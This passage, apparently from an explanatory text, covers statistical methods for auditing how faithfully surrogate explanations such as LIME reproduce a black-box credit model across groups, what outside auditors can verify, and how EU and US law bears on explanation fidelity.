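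For each person, the auditor fits the surrogate and records how much its output differs from the black box's on that person's own data. The auditor then draws new inputs from the chosen neighbourhood and computes the squared error and R² on them. It helps to repeat this at several distances, with a separate set of points for each, because when there are many features, almost none of the points drawn from a single wide neighbourhood are close to the person. Burger recommends reporting fidelity, the realism of the perturbed inputs, and the sensitivity of the coefficients separately instead of merging them into one reliability score.

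The auditor next averages these scores by group, by region of input space, and by group within each region. The regions could be bands of predicted probability, or the leaves of a small tree trained to predict a person's fidelity score from their features. If the gap between groups mostly disappears within regions, it is explained by where the groups lie in input space, and the auditor knows which applicants need a different surrogate. If the black box uses the protected attribute, the auditor can also run the swap described earlier and compare each person's two scores with a paired test.

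Every average needs a confidence interval based on the number of people, not the number of perturbed inputs. Burger's first experiment had 50 explained inputs with 4,500 scoring points each, which makes 225,000 comparisons but only 50 surrogates, so Burger computed bootstrap intervals by resampling the explained inputs. For a group of 200 applicants, an auditor would draw 200 of them at random with replacement, recompute the group's average, repeat this a few thousand times and report the range of the middle 95% of the results. Rerunning LIME with new random seeds on the same applicants shows how noisy the explainer is, but gives little information about the next 200 applicants.

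An audit of several groups and scores also involves many tests, some of which will look significant by chance. Van den Bulck and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among reported findings. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most $0.05k/m$, where $k$ is its position in the list, and treats that result and all those before it as significant.

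Suppose an audit runs 12 tests. The four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.006, 0.012 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.2. The corrected thresholds for these four are 0.004, 0.008, 0.0125 and 0.017, so the first three results count as findings and the fourth doesn't. Without the correction, all four would count. The auditor has to decide in advance which tests to correct together, because splitting them into small batches weakens the correction.

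### How many people an audit needs

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a difference between 90% and 95% class agreement. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.09+0.0475)}{0.05^2} \approx 430.$$

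The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The number rises quickly as the difference shrinks:

| Agreement in the two groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 85% and 95% | 140 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 |
| 93% and 95% | 2,200 |

Correcting for other tests raises these numbers. If the difference between 90% and 95% had to pass the strictest threshold in the 12-test example, each group would need about 760 people.

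Having many people from the majority group doesn't make up for having few from the minority. Even if the auditor knew the majority's 95% agreement exactly, confirming that the minority's is 90% would take about 280 of its members. In Balagopalan and colleagues' data on law students, a racial group with 2% of the test set would have about 40. At that size, the group's agreement would have to be about 76% or lower for the test to have at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some groups are too small to test at all. Van den Bulck and colleagues skipped comparisons with fewer than five usable observations in a group, and only two of the 100 German credit applicants they sampled were not foreign workers.

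A non-significant difference between groups is weak evidence of equal fidelity. An auditor can instead set the largest acceptable gap, such as 3 points, and check whether the gap's whole confidence interval lies within that limit. For a small group, the result will often be inconclusive, which is more useful to a lender than an unsupported pass.

An audit of fidelity, unlike an audit of accuracy, doesn't require knowing what happened to each person, because it only compares the surrogate with the black box. A lender can therefore include applicants from earlier years and applicants it refused, even though it will never learn whether those it refused would have repaid. It still needs to know each applicant's group, which it may not have recorded.

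### What outsiders can check

To run the audit above, an auditor must be able to query the black box at will. Applicants and campaign groups usually can't, but they could pool the decisions and explanations that people have received. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study whether this pooled data is enough to catch a company that makes up its explanations.

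One way to audit an explainer is to treat each explanation as a simple classifier together with the region where it is supposed to hold. Its local loss is the share of real people in that region for whom the simple classifier and the black box disagree. The auditor sees a random sample of people, with each person's decision and explanation, and tries to estimate what share of explanations have a local loss above some limit, such as 5%.

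To check one person's explanation, the auditor needs other people from the same region. If a region contains 1% of the population, a sample of 10,000 people will include about 100 of them. If it contains only one person in a million, the sample has a 99% chance of including nobody else from that region, and the auditor couldn't tell if the company had made up the explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of people needed can grow roughly in inverse proportion to the smallest region's share of the population. They also give a method that succeeds with about that many, so the size of the regions is the main obstacle.

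Sometimes a linear explanation can be accurate only over a small region. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, with the middle one in a different class from the other two. For a person on the outer sphere, any linear explanation that applies within a ball around them either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in that ball or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of features. That is about one person in 20,000 with 10 features, and fewer than one in a billion with 20.

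The spheres are a deliberately hard case, and lenders' data may be much easier. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that anchors can be audited on tables with few features, because the method looks for rules that cover many people. LIME is harder to audit because its output doesn't include the region where the explanation applies. An outsider who finds a similar applicant whose decision contradicts the explanation can't prove it wrong if the lender can reply that it was never meant to cover that applicant.

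An auditor who has access to the model and can choose the inputs can test as many points as necessary, even inside a tiny region. About 1,800 queries are enough to estimate a 5% disagreement rate to within one percentage point. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore conclude that auditing needs a third party with more access than the public has, possibly to the model's parameters or training data. Access to the parameters would also help against a lender that detects an auditor's queries and answers them differently. Passing such an audit is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can match the black box and still mislead in other ways.

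### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats credit scoring, education and employment as high-risk uses of AI. Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output has the right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This arguably requires the explanation to be somewhat faithful, since one that names the wrong factors doesn't describe the main elements of the decision. But the article sets no measure or minimum level of fidelity. Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that it also doesn't mention differences in explanations between social groups.

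Data protection law similarly gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision but doesn't include a test of whether a surrogate provides it. Günther and colleagues cite research arguing that explanations like LIME's fail to serve their purpose in many legal settings and don't give people enough information to contest a decision.

The American rules on credit refusals, described earlier, are closer to a fidelity requirement, because the stated reasons must be accurate. But the rules apply to each notice separately, so they don't require notices to be equally accurate for every group. General anti-discrimination law might apply to a lender whose notices were accurate for men and often wrong for women, but someone would first have to show the difference. A refused applicant sees only one explanation, so the evidence would have to come from the lender's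 audit or from a regulator with access to the model.
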